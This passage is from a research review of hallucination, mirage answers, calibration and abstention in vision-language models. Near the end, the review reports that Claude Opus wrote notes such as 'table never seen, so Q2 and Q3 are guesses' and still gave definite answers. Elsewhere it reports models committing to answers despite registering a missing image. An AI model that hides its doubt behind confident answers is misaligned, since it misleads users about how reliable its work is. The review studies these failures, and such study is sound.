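| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.2 | 17.8 | 91.7 | 23.8 |

GPT-5 failed about 48% of the changed controls, which had no famous figure to recall, and almost all of the changed illusions. The familiar pattern therefore lowered its accuracy by about 48 points. Qwen2.5-VL-72B failed three quarters of the changed controls, and the pattern lowered its accuracy by only another 6 points. Sun and colleagues attribute the Qwen models' failures mainly to limited vision, but this isn't certain, because a model that answers "same" whenever it is unsure would produce similar numbers.

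Sun and colleagues also instructed the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On the size illusions, GPT-5 gained 64 points on the changed drawings and lost 84 on the originals. This looks more like a switch from nearly always answering "same" to mostly answering "different", because a model that could compare the circles would do well on both sets. Sun and colleagues instead take it as a sign that GPT-5 can see the difference when it doesn't rely on memory.

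A model that recalls an answer in this way still uses the picture. The questions about illusions and controls are the same, so the drawing must trigger the memorised answer. The experiment uses line drawings of famous figures, and few photographs have a standard caption as these figures do. The closest parallel with photographs is Lan and colleagues' test with replaced objects, in which the rest of the scene led models to report an object that was no longer there.

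### Long answers

Hallucinations become more frequent towards the end of a long description. The common explanation is that errors accumulate, because each new word depends on the words before it. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested whether length itself is the cause. They had three 2023 models (LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat) describe 500 COCO photographs, and recorded how far into each description the invented objects appeared.

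In one run, they then cropped the photographs to a central square with about a third of the original area. In another, they left the photographs whole, added two sentences of correct description to the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the answer, and adding more sentences of description moved them earlier still.

Length alone would not have this effect. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model continues with plausible guesses once it has mentioned everything it recognises. Cropping leaves fewer objects to recognise, and a description in the prompt already mentions some of them. A model describing a kitchen might mention the stove and the table, then add a bowl of fruit that isn't there. The measurements show only when hallucinations appear, so they don't establish how many more there are.

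Models often hallucinate the same objects in a photograph even when the prompt changes. With five different prompts for each photograph, about 70% of hallucinated mentions were of objects that a model hallucinated under at least two prompts. The model's interpretation of the scene therefore seems to determine what it hallucinates.

Zheng and colleagues used this regularity to reduce hallucination. They identified objects a model was likely to invent, partly by asking it what might lie outside the frame, and lowered the probability of the words for those objects. The share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with an invented object fell from 52.2% to 41.6%. The descriptions still averaged about 100 words or tokens and mentioned about 80% of the real objects. Hallucination fell less for the newer Qwen2-VL, from 50.3% to 46.1% of descriptions on AMBER.

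### Answers without a picture

The mirage experiments ask models about images that are not provided. On Phantom-0, a question set from Asadi and colleagues, leading models described the absent images over 60% of the time, though the rates for individual models are shown only in a chart. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5, given only the response, judged whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Every response that did neither counted as a mirage. One of the added instructions that raised the rates told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence.

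When an image is missing, models invent specific details, which differ between models. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide that was not attached, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind. It gave diseases far more often than normal findings.

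Training on ordinary data can enable a model to answer questions about an image without using it. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading VLM they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10%. The wording of the questions and answer options evidently contains a lot of information about the right answer. A VLM trained on such data could score well without learning to read X-rays.

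### Why the training loss allows it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, turn this observation into a mathematical argument. Training adjusts a model to minimise a loss, the average surprise at the correct answer $A$ given the question $Q$ and the image $V$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(A \mid Q, V)\right].$$

The best possible model that uses the image reaches a loss of $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty that remains about the answer when one knows both the question and the image. The best possible model that ignores the image reaches $H(A \mid Q)$, the uncertainty that remains when one knows only the question. The difference is the conditional mutual information,

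$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

which measures how much the image adds once the question is known. If the question mostly gives the answer away, the difference is small.

Suppose that 95% of the bananas in a training set are yellow, 5% are green, and the picture always shows which. A model that uses the picture can reach a loss of 0. A model that ignores the picture and always assigns 95% to "yellow" and 5% to "green" has a loss of about 0.20, compared with 0.69 for an even split. This is most of the possible reduction in loss, but the model labels every green banana yellow with 95% confidence. It is also perfectly calibrated on this set, because its 95% confidence matches its accuracy.

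This argument shows that training may put little pressure on models to use the image, but it doesn't show that they fail to use it. In the example, the model that uses the image still has the lower loss, so enough training could in principle produce it. The pressure also varies with the data. Across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues studied, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, access to the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. They add that if the language model can already predict most answers from its earlier training on text, the remaining errors provide only a weak signal for training the visual side.

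The training loss is an average over training examples, and in ordinary training data each question comes with the image it is about. The loss therefore doesn't depend on how the model answers when the image is blank or unrelated to the question. Those answers depend on how the model generalises from other cases.

Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images $v$ that usually accompany such a question:

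$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q)\, dv.$$

Here $\varnothing$ stands for a missing image and $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ for the images the model's training makes likely. If one kind of image dominates, the model answers as though it had received that kind. People tend to photograph and ask about noteworthy things, which would explain why the invented medical images so often show disease. However, this averaging is an assumption that the proof does not establish.

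### Training models to decline

The remedy, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the connector between the vision encoder and the language model to pick the correct image for a question from five candidates. The second pairs each training question with four different images. The model learns to answer when shown the correct image and to decline when shown a blank image, a wrong image from the same domain or a wrong image from another domain. For a question about a chest X-ray, the wrong images might be another patient's X-ray and a page of text.

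Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models on 3,000 questions in this way, repeating some with different random seeds for a total of 15 runs, and tested them on 1,000 other questions. The judge, GPT-5.5, received a caption of the image the model saw, so it could recognise an honest description of the wrong image. Training reduced the share of blank and wrong images that produced a mirage from 45–88% to 3–18%. These rates are probably too high, because human annotators agreed with only about 60% of the judge's mirage verdicts in a sample of 420 responses.

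In further runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they varied the training examples of the second stage and left out the first. The middle columns give the percentage of responses that were mirages, and the last column the percentage of correct images on which the model failed to answer:

| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same domain | Wrong image, other domain | Declined on correct image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
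| None (original model) | 72 | 37 | 25 | 2 |
| Correct images only | 100 | 94 | 96 | 0 |
| Correct and blank images | 0 | 92 | 92 | 0 |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91 | 72 | 69 | 0 |
| Correct, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0 | 17 | 1 | 22 |

These results fit the argument about absent images well. Training on examples with blank images eliminated mirages on blank images but did not reduce them on wrong images. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images helped little. A model seems to learn to decline on the kinds of input it was trained to decline.

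The rise to nearly 100% after training on correct images alone may be partly due to the short answers used in training. A model that gives only a short answer has no room to say that the image is wrong. Telling the original model to answer directly, without any training, raised its overall mirage rate from 45% to 90%.

There is much less support for the argument that the loss hardly rewards looking at the image. Ahmed and colleagues prove that if the loss includes a particular contrast between correct and incorrect images, a model that ignores the image can't be optimal. But when they trained with that contrast, mirages stayed near the original level. TIDE's first stage uses a different, simpler contrast, which alone raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45% to 73%. The improvement comes from training on invalid images paired with the right response, and it doesn't show that the model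 has learned to look more carefully at valid ones.

On ordinary images, TIDE made the models decline to answer more often. Over four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of correct images on which the model declined rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, ranging from 3.5% to 25%. Its accuracy was 47% before TIDE and between 46% and 53% after. In one run with InternVL3-8B, the model declined on 44% of correct images and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%.

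The training did not measurably reduce the model's errors when it was given a sharp image. On HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the picture, accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference well within sampling error. The trained model also declined to answer more often as Ahmed and colleagues blurred a correct image, from 29% to 63% of the time. Some of those refusals are surely right, since blur removes evidence.

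### Noticing a missing image and answering anyway

A model might describe a black picture because nothing inside it distinguishes that picture from a photograph. It might also represent the difference and produce an answer regardless. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, tried to separate these cases with 1,000 questions and nine open models, which gives 9,000 pairs of model and question. They asked each question with its photograph and again with a black image, and took three measurements:

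- **Latent Anomaly Detection** is the increase in the log-probability per token of sentences such as "The image is completely black" when the black image replaces the photograph. Hong and Quan count the black image as registered if the increase exceeds 1.5, which means that the typical token becomes at least 4.5 times as probable.
- **Visual Necessity Score** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the model's next-token probabilities with the photograph and with the black image. A score above 1 means that the image matters to the output.
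- **The response to the black image** shows whether the model refuses or commits to an answer. A further number, the Competition Score, gives the margin by which the model's own response is more probable than the best refusal sentence.

The measurements sort the pairs into four groups:

| Black image registered? | Output depends on the image? | Response to the black image | Share of pairs | Accuracy with the photograph |
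|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | not assessed | any | 5.6% | 66.6% |
| Yes | No | any | 18.6% | 69.4% |
| Yes | Yes | answers | 28.1% | 69.9% |
| Yes | Yes | refuses | 47.8% | 73.4% |

Hong and Quan call the 28.1% "visual sycophancy". In an earlier version of the paper, they reported 75.9% because their test relied on the Competition Score and counted thousands of explicit refusals as answers. They withdrew that number in the corrected version.

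The 28.1% is a share of all pairs and describes responses to a black image. It does not measure how many errors on clean images occur when a model perceives the correct answer but gives a different one. The accuracies in the table imply that pairs in this group account for about 29% of the wrong answers to the original photographs, almost exactly their share of all answers. Pairs where the model correctly refuses when the image is black account for about 44%. A model that notices a missing image can therefore still misread a real one, and whether it answers without an image hardly predicts whether its answer to the original photograph will be wrong.

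Some of the answers to black images are also reasonable. About a third of the questions come from POPE, where "no" is a sensible reply to a question about an object in a black picture. Hong and Quan acknowledge that their protocol counts answers based on prior expectation as commitments. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states, which told black images from photographs with at least 99% accuracy. This shows that the internal states encode whether a picture is present, but not that they encode the correct answer to a question about a real photograph.

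Models differed widely in how often they showed the pattern, which occurred in 71.8% of pairs for Pixtral-12B and 0.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Within the Qwen2.5-VL generation, larger models showed it more often, from 25.5% of pairs at 7B to 40.1% at 72B. Hong and Quan suspect that changes in the later stages of training explain Qwen3-VL's low rates, which would fit Ahmed and colleagues' finding that models can learn to decline. But Qwen3-VL-32B invents objects in over a quarter of its descriptions on AMBER, so training may largely fix the response to black images without fixing hallucination on clean ones.

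### Is a clean image clean for the model?

All of these explanations assume that the model receives roughly what a person sees, which is not always true. A vision encoder works with a limited number of patches, so software may shrink a large photograph or cut it into tiles first. Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 pixels across to 400 reduces a letter 20 pixels high to 2 pixels, so a label that a person can read in the original is illegible in the model's input. One could therefore argue that many supposed hallucinations on clean images are errors on degraded images.

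The objection is reasonable for fine detail. It could explain misread small print, wrong values from a crowded chart and missed differences between nearly equal lines. The Qwen models' failures on the control drawings may be of this kind, since those drawings contained no famous illusion to mislead them.

An encoder can also lose information without shrinking anything. CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, assigns almost the same vector to both pictures in each pair of the MMVP benchmark, although another encoder separates them easily. Liu, Deng and Zach found that LLaVA-1.5 answered 57% of 122 yes/no questions from MMVP correctly, barely better than guessing. It also answered "yes" to 83% of them, so even here the encoder is not the only problem. Taking the answer from the lowest-energy layer raised accuracy to 65% with the same encoder.

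Encoder limits explain invented objects much less well. When LLaVA-1.5 rejected objects it had invented in Han and colleagues' test, the encoder had processed the same picture both times, so it must have passed on enough information to reject them. Zheng and colleagues also left the photographs unchanged when they added sentences to the prompt. Lan and colleagues' experiment with deleted patch vectors weakly suggests that answering questions about ordinary objects requires little visual detail.

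Giving the model an enlarged crop of the relevant area can help tell the two kinds of error apart. If it then reads the label correctly, the original error was probably due to low resolution. If it still reports a chair beside an empty table, a lack of pixels is an unlikely cause. Resolution errors are no easier to spot from the look of the image, because a shrunken photograph usually still looks sharp. A model that lowers its confidence only for blur, noise or darkness would miss them too.

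## Do models express doubt when they misread a clean image?

Models rarely express doubt in words when they misread a clean image. Most VLMs tested in 2025 stated an average confidence of about 90% or more, even on benchmarks where they got half the answers wrong. In small open models, the probabilities of the words in an answer separate right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence does. When a clean image doesn't contain the answer, most models answer anyway, but they decline much more often if the prompt says they can.

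### Stated confidence on ordinary benchmarks

Xuan and colleagues had models reason step by step and then give an answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%. Their benchmarks included MMMU-Pro, which has questions about images from many academic subjects, and MathVision, which has math problems with figures. They report accuracy and ECE but not average confidence. The average can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every confidence bin.

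| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | Highest possible average confidence | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 78% | 56.0% | 0.111 | 67% |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 86% | 52.4% | 0.327 | 85% |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 95% | 51.0% | 0.447 | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 97% | 43.0% | 0.535 | 97% |
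| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 93% | 40.8% | 0.580 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 88% | 24.9% | 0.660 | 91% |

Xuan and colleagues found most models overconfident across a wide range of bins, so these models' average confidence is probably close to the highest value their accuracy and ECE allow. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 22 points lower on MathVision than on MMMU-Pro, but its confidence apparently stayed at about 97%. Differences in ECE between most of these models therefore mainly reflect differences in accuracy. A weaker model has a worse ECE because it states about the same confidence but is wrong more often.

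OpenAI's o3 is an exception, because it stated lower confidence on harder questions. On a video benchmark from the same study, its accuracy was 74.6% on perception questions and 41.7% on questions that required applying what the video taught. The ECE values imply that its average confidence was at least 67% on the first set and at most 51% on the second. This doesn't show that o3 could identify its own errors within a set, since it may have recognised the harder type of question and lowered its confidence on all of them equally. An AUROC for each set would show whether it could, but the study reports only ECE.

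Xuan and colleagues attribute the better results of o3 and o4-mini to their ability to use images in their reasoning. The evidence for this is weak. OpenAI has not published how it trained either model, and o4-mini's ECE on a second mathematics benchmark, MathVista, was 0.388, almost as bad as Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 0.418.

A wrong answer on such benchmarks may come from missing knowledge or bad reasoning, even if the model read the image correctly. IsoBench, another test in the study, helps separate these causes by presenting the same content as an image or as text, such as a mathematical function as a graph or a formula. On the mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ECE of 0.008 with formulas. With graphs, it was right 60% of the time and its ECE was 0.353, so its average confidence may have been as high as 96%. The mathematics was the same, so the model was apparently misreading graphs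 without lowering its confidence much. The ECE of o3 hardly changed, at 0.075 with formulas and 0.088 with graphs.

The study also tested a two-stage prompt. The model first describes the image and states its confidence in the description, then answers the question and gives a second confidence that takes the first into account. Across IsoBench, this lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's ECE from 0.431 to 0.365, but accuracy also rose, from 53.7% to 57.0%. If the model was overconfident throughout, half of the improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy and the other half from a small drop in average confidence, from about 97% to 94%.

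### Yes-or-no confidence

Users often need to know only whether to trust an answer, so Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, classified the answers of three open models as "confident" or "not confident". They measured alignment, the share of answers that were either confident and right or unconfident and wrong. They compared each model's stated confidence with its token probability and with the agreement among several sampled answers.

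Stated confidence had the lowest alignment in most cases, and the errors were mostly toward overconfidence. On 500 questions from Visual7W, a set of basic questions about photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was confident but wrong in 32.6% of cases and unconfident but right in 9.0%. Asking it to judge its answer in a second turn made it more overconfident, changing these figures to 43.2% and 1.8%.

The comparison favours the other signals, however. Token probability and agreement need a threshold above which an answer counts as confident, and Ding and colleagues fitted it on separate questions from the same dataset. Plain stated confidence had no such adjustment. If a model is usually wrong, a fitted threshold can reach a high alignment by rejecting nearly everything. LLaVA-1.5 provides a convenient baseline, because it disowned all its answers when the prompt said "I don't think your answer is right".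 Its alignment in that condition is simply its error rate:

| Dataset | Stated confidence | Token probability | Rejecting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyn-VQA | 53% | 85% | 90% |
| MMMU-Pro | 25% | 68% | 68% |
| Visual7W | 41% | 71% | 58% |

Token probability did better than rejecting every answer only on Visual7W, the most relevant of the three datasets here because its questions need little beyond looking at the photograph. Even there, part of its advantage over stated confidence came from the threshold. When Ding and colleagues also asked the models for a numerical probability and fitted a threshold to it, the alignment of stated confidence on Visual7W rose from 41% to 61% for LLaVA-1.5, and from 28% to 61% for DeepSeek-VL2, whose token probability reached 63%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, stated confidence was already at 58% without a fitted threshold, compared with 60% for token probability.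 The models' stated confidence therefore contains more information than their plain "certain" suggests, and the advantage of token probability varies a lot between models.

### Stated confidence against token probability

Ferdous used AUROC, which needs no threshold, to compare stated confidence with token probability on the same answers by Qwen2-VL-2B, the model whose stated confidence barely changed between kinds of picture. On the 100 clean food photographs, the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for token probability.

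Accuracy on the clean photographs was 0.99, so both numbers depend on about one error, and these photographs alone provide almost no evidence about which signal is better. Ferdous gives a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.97 for token probability, but he computed it by resampling the same 100 answers, so it can't show how much the result would change with a different error.

The degraded photographs provide more errors. The counts in this table follow from the reported accuracies and roughly 100 photographs per condition:

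| Condition | Errors | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strongest rotation | 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Strongest JPEG compression | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Strongest motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strongest loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate darkness | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strongest glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe darkness | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

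Token probability did better in every row except the last, by 0.22 to 0.45 in the four conditions with 7 to 13 errors. The same 100 photographs appear in every condition, so the errors may overlap and the rows are not independent tests. Still, the consistent pattern suggests a real difference for this model and task.

These results are also relevant to clean images. Every photograph in a condition received the same treatment, so a score that tracked only degradation would have an AUROC of about 0.5 within that condition. The high values suggest that token probability responded to something else, such as how closely a dish resembled the other options. The control isn't perfect, because the same filter degrades some photographs more than others.

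Neither stated confidence nor token probability was much use in severe darkness, where the model performed no better than guessing. Compared with clean photographs, stated confidence fell by 0.029 and token probability by 0.057, while accuracy fell by 0.77.

The second model in the study, SmolVLM, rarely stated a confidence. With the best of three prompts, it gave a usable number for one of five trial photographs and only named the dish for the others. Its token probability had an AUROC of 0.77 on clean photographs, but this was based on about three errors, and the interval ran from 0.58 to 1.00. In several other conditions the interval included 0.5, the value expected by chance.

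Ferdous used one prompt per model for the main runs and acknowledges that the prompt may have contributed to Qwen2-VL-2B's nearly constant confidence. The prompt included worked examples, which a small model might copy.

### Larger and compressed models

A follow-up by Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family and with quantised models. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, in this case 4, so that it needs less memory. The figures are averages over 19 conditions, only one of which used clean photographs:

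| Model | Accuracy | Answers with a stated confidence | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, full precision | 90.4% | 99% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 2B, 4-bit | 88.8% | 64% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7B, 4-bit | 93.5% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

Ferdous concludes that the gap between token probability and stated confidence widens as models grow, because it is 0.19 for the 4-bit 2B model and 0.29 for the 4-bit 7B model. The comparison rightly holds precision constant, but quantisation had made the 2B model's token probability much less informative. At full precision, the 2B model has a gap of 0.39, larger than that of the 4-bit 7B model. The data support a more modest conclusion, that the larger model's stated confidence is still much less informative than its token probability. Without results for a full-precision 7B model, they can't show whether the gap widens with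 size.

ECE hides this gap. For the full-precision 2B model, it was lower for stated confidence (0.011) than for token probability (0.053).

One result did not replicate. In severe darkness, the full-precision 2B model scored 22% in the first study and 60% in the follow-up, although both used the same dataset, sample size and nominal severity. The follow-up tested its prompts on more photographs before choosing one and counted bare replies such as "Beignets" as answers, which may explain some of the difference. The 38-point gap is a good reason not to rely on the exact values in either study.

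Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) used much larger samples of answers about undamaged pictures in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They collected 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of four open models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on each of three benchmarks, including POPE. They measured seven confidence signals from inside the models, including token probability and classifiers trained on internal states. On the original images, the median AUROC of the seven signals was between 0.72 and 0.83 in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. They also showed that a model's confidence can change greatly while the wording of its answer stays the same, so confidence is a separate output that can fail in its own ways.

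A range of 0.72 to 0.83 is clearly better than guessing but worse than the 0.91 to 0.98 in most of Ferdous's conditions. It is the more trustworthy estimate for ordinary questions about ordinary photographs because each test included 500 errors. The largest of the four models, Gemma 3 12B, ranged from 0.73 to 0.77, no higher than the 2B model from another family, so these results give no sign that size alone improves the signal.

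### When a clean picture does not contain the answer

If a sharp photograph shows a sign from behind, a model asked to read the sign should decline. Tests of this kind are easier to build than tests of misreading because the tester knows the right response in advance, but they provide little evidence about whether a model can detect its own misreadings.

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, built such a test from unedited photographs. An AI model wrote the questions, and He and Chen removed those whose wording gave away whether they had an answer. A manual check of 100 test examples found 93% labelled correctly. They then compared two prompts. One simply asked the question, and the other asked whether the picture was sufficient to answer it:

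| Models | Prompt | Declined, unanswerable questions | Declined, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | Answer the question | 11.4% | 0% |
| Eight open models | Is it answerable? | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Three closed models | Answer the question | 16.3% | 2.0% |
| Three closed models | Is it answerable? | 94.9% | 31.6% |

The second prompt made the models more cautious, and the closed models wrongly rejected nearly a third of the answerable questions. But the rejection rate rose much more for unanswerable questions, so the models could distinguish the two kinds fairly well when asked. He and Chen suggest that training rewards models for producing answers. They also found that in one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the internal states before a direct answer separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90.

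He and Chen did not indicate in their first prompt that declining was allowed. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) always offered "Cannot determine" as an option, but the results were still poor. They rendered rooms in a simulator, placed furniture in front of an object until less than 5% of the object was visible, and asked about properties such as its size or position. Seven reviewers checked the scenes and removed questions that a person could not answer reliably about partly hidden objects.

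They report precision, the share of a model's abstentions that fell on unanswerable questions, and recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. Since 22% of the questions were unanswerable, these two figures also determine how often a model declined an answerable question:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.9% | 63.6% | 25% |
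| GPT-5-mini | 62.9% | 8.4% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.5% | 21.1% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.7% | 49.4% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.8% | 51.4% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.4% | 45.5% | 13% |

None of the eight models exceeded 55% on both measures, though Gemini 3 Flash came close. This threshold makes the models look slightly worse than they are. Gemini 3 Flash declined unanswerable questions more than five times as often as answerable ones, so its abstentions help indicate which questions are unanswerable. It still answered almost half of the questions about objects that were not visible, and GPT-5.4 answered nearly four fifths.

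The models usually did well when asked whether the object was visible, but when asked about its size, they did not take into account that it was hidden. Prompting the models to check the evidence before answering raised GPT-5-mini's recall from 8.4% to 30.4%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2% to 54.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a small test with real photographs that comes closer to misreading. They photographed 35 pairs of similar objects twice, once from nearer each object, and asked the models each time which object was physically larger, with an option to abstain. GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers for 30 of the 35 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 23, each time choosing the object that looked larger in the photograph. In each of these cases at least one answer must be wrong, but the model did not abstain on either photograph. The photographs were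 sharp, but some may not have been sufficient in the strict sense, since people also misjudge sizes in photographs.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, tested 16 VLMs on pairs of simulated physics videos. In a typical pair, one video shows where a ball ends up, and the other hides the outcome behind a wall or stops before it. A third kind of unanswerable case uses the full video with an impossible question, such as one about a ball of a colour that does not appear. A model has to answer in the first case and decline in the others. The score combines the two abilities:

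$$\text{PECS} = \text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\ \text{correct abstention rate} - \text{false abstention rate}).$$

A model that never declines gets 0, and so does one that always declines. With a prompt that didn't mention abstaining, the best score was 0.292, by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The second prompt told models to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. The abstention rates, in per cent, changed as follows:

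| Model | Unanswerable, plain prompt | Unanswerable, with permission | Answerable, plain prompt | Answerable, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 | 78 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 83 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 10 | 57 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38 | 66 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43 | 76 | 2.8 | 25.6 |

The gain had little downside for the larger models. GPT-5 declined 47 points more of the unanswerable cases and less than one point more of the answerable ones, with no loss of accuracy. This is a much better tradeoff than in Zhang and colleagues' rooms. Permission to decline worked less well for Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, which then refused a quarter of the questions it could have answered.

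The models declined impossible questions much more often than questions for which the visual evidence was missing. For one group of scenes, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the plain prompt declined 55% of the impossible questions but only 6.5% of the questions about videos that stopped too early. An overall abstention rate can therefore look respectable even if a model rarely abstains when visual evidence is missing.

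Pramono and colleagues argue that the models' internal states reflect missing evidence but their answers don't. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B for one type of unanswerable case and tested them on another, getting AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.91. The classifiers did nearly as well on videos where the model had answered anyway. These values are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test results to pick the best layer for each pair of types. A classifier can also detect information that doesn't affect the model's answer.

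To test for that, they added the pattern for "unanswerable" to the model's internal states while it answered questions it could answer. Abstentions rose from 11% to 54% when the prompt permitted "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% with the plain prompt. The pattern can therefore influence the answer, but in this model the plain prompt almost completely blocked the effect. In LLaVA-Video-7B, the same intervention worked about equally well with both prompts, so the explanation doesn't apply to every model.

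An explicit instruction helps on natural images as well as simulated videos. In one test from *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (2026), Wang and Nalisnick asked models to sort pictures into ten categories, such as dog or automobile, when some pictures fit none of them. Without further instructions, models often forced those pictures into a category. Telling them to reply "unknown" when they couldn't classify a picture brought near-perfect results in several settings.

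The 2025 preprint *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* gives an example of how much the prompt can change a model's response. A small Qwen model had to classify a drawing of random lines as a normal or abnormal ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It described a regular rhythm with all the expected waves and answered "normal". When the prompt allowed "unknown" for anything that didn't look like an ECG, the same model described intersecting lines and answered "unknown".

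The instruction helps because the model can recognise what is in the picture, but the original prompt doesn't give it the option to say so. It should help much less when the model has misread the picture, because the model detects no problem. Results on specialist images are consistent with this. When asked to classify galaxies by shape, the models could not identify which pictures were ambiguous, and the instruction did not make their abstentions reliable. Wang and Nalisnick attribute this to a lack of expert knowledge.

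### How much do the largest models hold back?

Some models express doubt in writing and then give a definite answer. In TRAPSBench, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL expressed doubt in its reasoning in 24% of the sampled cases where it then invented an answer. *Seeking in Space* (2026) reports the same behaviour in newer commercial models, which explored a space and then answered questions about it. Claude Opus noted in 37.4% of its episodes that it had never seen an object, but answered the question about it anyway. One of its notes reads "table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses".

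The scoring encouraged guessing, because declining an answerable question earned nothing and a guess might be right. Claude Opus got the highest score for active exploration without declining once. Under the same rules, GPT-6.1 Terra rejected 84.1% of the unanswerable questions, while GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku declined 32% to 42% of the questions whose evidence they had not found. With such incentives, a low abstention rate is weak evidence that a model fails to detect when it lacks an answer. The notes also show that a user who sees only the final answer may miss a doubt the model wrote down.

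There is reasonably good evidence that open models of up to about 12 billion parameters hold unexpressed information about their errors when they misread images that do contain the answer. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' tests include hundreds of errors on undamaged images, and signals inside the models ranked right answers above wrong ones about three quarters of the time or more. The evidence that stated confidence is much worse on the same clean images is weaker, because Ferdous's direct comparison had only one error on a clean image and Ding and colleagues' results depend partly on fitted thresholds.

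The question is still open for the largest models. Many of their developers don't reveal token probabilities, and none of these studies compares a frontier model's stated confidence with an internal signal on clean, answerable images. The results for o3 show that a large model's stated confidence can at least follow the difficulty of a set of questions. A useful next test would measure the AUROC of both signals on the same answers, using a large open model and several hundred of its misreadings of hand-checked photographs.

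## How can real uncertainty be told apart from spotting bad images?

A model whose confidence drops on blurred photographs may be estimating how likely it is to be wrong, or it may only be detecting the blur. Blurred photographs alone can't show which, because confidence would drop either way. The difference shows up on poor-quality images that still make the question easy to answer, and on clear images that the model still gets wrong.

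Let $v$ be the image, $q$ the question, $a$ the model's answer and $c$ its confidence. If the model has real uncertainty, then

$$c(v,q,a) = P(a \text{ is correct} \mid \text{what the model has extracted from } v \text{ and } q).$$

The condition is there because, given the picture itself, an answer is simply right or wrong. For a degradation detector,

$$c(v,q,a) = g(s(v)),$$

where $s(v)$ is the quality of the image and $g$ is any function that turns quality into a confidence. The question and the answer do not appear on the right-hand side. A detector would give the same confidence to "there is a sofa" and "there is a potted plant" about the same living room, whether or not the plant exists.

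If $g$ returns the model's actual accuracy at each quality level, the detector's ECE is 0, but its AUROC on clean images is still 0.5.

### How a pooled score hides the difference

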